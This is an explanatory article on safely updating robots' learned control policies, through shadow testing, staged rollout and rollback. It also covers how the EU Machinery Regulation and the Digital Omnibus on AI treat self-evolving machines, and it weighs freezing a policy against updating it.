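4. *Run the new policy without giving it control.* On working robots, the new policy receives live sensor readings and computes commands, while the old policy does the driving. Engineers look into large disagreements. This catches software faults, slow responses and strange reactions to real images. It can't show where the new policy's commands would have led, because the robot never carries them out.
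5. *Release it to a few robots.* Now the new policy's actions have consequences, so engineers can discover that it brakes late on a slope or wears out the motors.
6. *Keep the old version ready.* If failures increase, the robots switch back. This limits the damage from faults that got through the other steps.

The fifth step can keep many robots from getting stuck. Suppose the new policy has a fault that leaves a robot stuck on one trip in a thousand, and each robot makes 100 trips a day. If all 500 robots received the update at once, about 50 would get stuck on the first day. If only five received it, one would get stuck about every two days, and engineers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure within six days. If the fault affected only one trip in 10,000, that chance would fall to 26%. The new policy also has no operating record, so the maker should release it to more robots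 in stages.

Switching back to the old policy helps only if that policy still works. Here, robots running it would slide on the wet paving, so they would also need a rule to avoid that paving or stop in the rain. Switching back also cannot free a robot that is already in a river.

In *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) propose a safety argument for systems that change themselves. At every moment, the system must be in a safe configuration, changing safely to another, moving safely to a fail-safe state or already in one. Engineers can apply the same argument to updates from outside the system. For example, a drone that restarts its software in mid-air may crash during the restart even if its old and new policies are both good. Bragg and Habli leave most of the work, collecting evidence for each claim, to whoever uses the argument.

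Several steps are harder when the robot is alone and far away. No similar robots are in service to try the update first, so engineers need a duplicate at home for testing. Sending the update can also be slow. Physical Intelligence's model has nearly five billion parameters. At two bytes each, sending them all over an underwater acoustic link at 10,000 bits per second would take about 90 days. A smaller policy, or an update that changes only a few parameters, would be much more practical.

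### European rules for machines that change

Manufacturers normally have to show that a machine is safe before they sell it, which is harder if the machine will keep changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, has provisions for such machines. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. An amendment in July 2026 did not change that date, according to a note by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The Regulation covers most robots in factories, warehouses and shops, but leaves most aircraft, road vehicles and ships to other laws.

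Its main requirements for machines that learn or change are:

- Before sale, the manufacturer has to assess foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour".
- Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
- Neither a machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. This includes the machine's learning phase.
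- Software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must record data about their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. For all machines, a log must show which versions of the safety software people have uploaded in the past five years.

The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. It would therefore restrict a robot arm that learned by swinging tools near workers, but not a robot that risked only getting itself stuck as it learned.

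An independent body has to assess self-evolving systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function, such as detecting people so that the robot can stop. A learned policy for sorting parcels does not need this assessment if a separate, conventional system protects people. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to keep learning out of the safety system, which Zhao and colleagues also suggested on statistical grounds.

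An update can also count as a "substantial modification", but only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protection necessary, such as a guard that requires changes to the safety control system. A business that makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties and must have the machine's safety reassessed. For example, a warehouse owner might make a substantial modification by retraining an arm to swing heavy boxes at twice the speed. A routine update that the manufacturer had planned would not count, though it would still have to meet the safety requirements.

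It is less clear which machines count as self-evolving, because the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition, according to the testing and certification company Intertek (2025). Engineers would apply the term to a policy that keeps learning in service, but it could also cover one that learned during development and then stayed fixed. An official guide may help. The EU's Machinery Expert Group was still drafting it in April 2026, with AI among the topics, according to the group's draft minutes (MEG, 2026). Participants asked whether the guide could impose binding requirements or would only offer advice.

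The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act whose requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that this leaves workers in a "two-year limbo" without protections on matters such as data quality.

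There is a gap, but it is smaller than that phrase suggests. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the regulation's own safety requirements apply in full from January, even though technical standards on AI are not yet available under it. The same amendment delays the AI Act's direct requirements for AI in other regulated products until 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will have its AI rules by then.

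### The case for freezing a policy, and the case against

A frozen policy is easier to trust than one that is updated in service. Its operating record grows every day, it can't lose skills through retraining, and investigators know which software was running when an accident happened. An update can introduce a fault into every robot in a fleet at once. If broad training already covers most of the changes a robot is likely to meet, these are good reasons to leave the policy alone.

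But freezing a policy does not keep the risk constant. Yan and colleagues argue that, in theory, no static model can fully adapt to changing surroundings. The helicopter Ingenuity crashed with software that had worked on dozens of flights, because it was flying over different terrain. Bragg and Habli point out that safety evidence depends on predictions about how a system and its surroundings will behave, so engineers have to revisit the evidence when those predictions fail, even if nobody has changed the software. Bragg and Habli also argue that too many restrictions on learning can make a system less safe.

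Whether to update the policy depends on how much a change has raised the risk of failure and how much longer the robot has to work. Suppose a robot normally has a 0.1% chance of an irreversible failure each month, and a change raises this to 1%. An update would bring it back to 0.1%, but has a 2% chance of destroying the robot. The update lowers the overall risk of losing the robot if it has more than about two months of work left. Over a year, that risk is about 11% with the frozen policy and 3% with the update. If a ship is coming to collect the robot next month, it is safer to leave the policy as it is.
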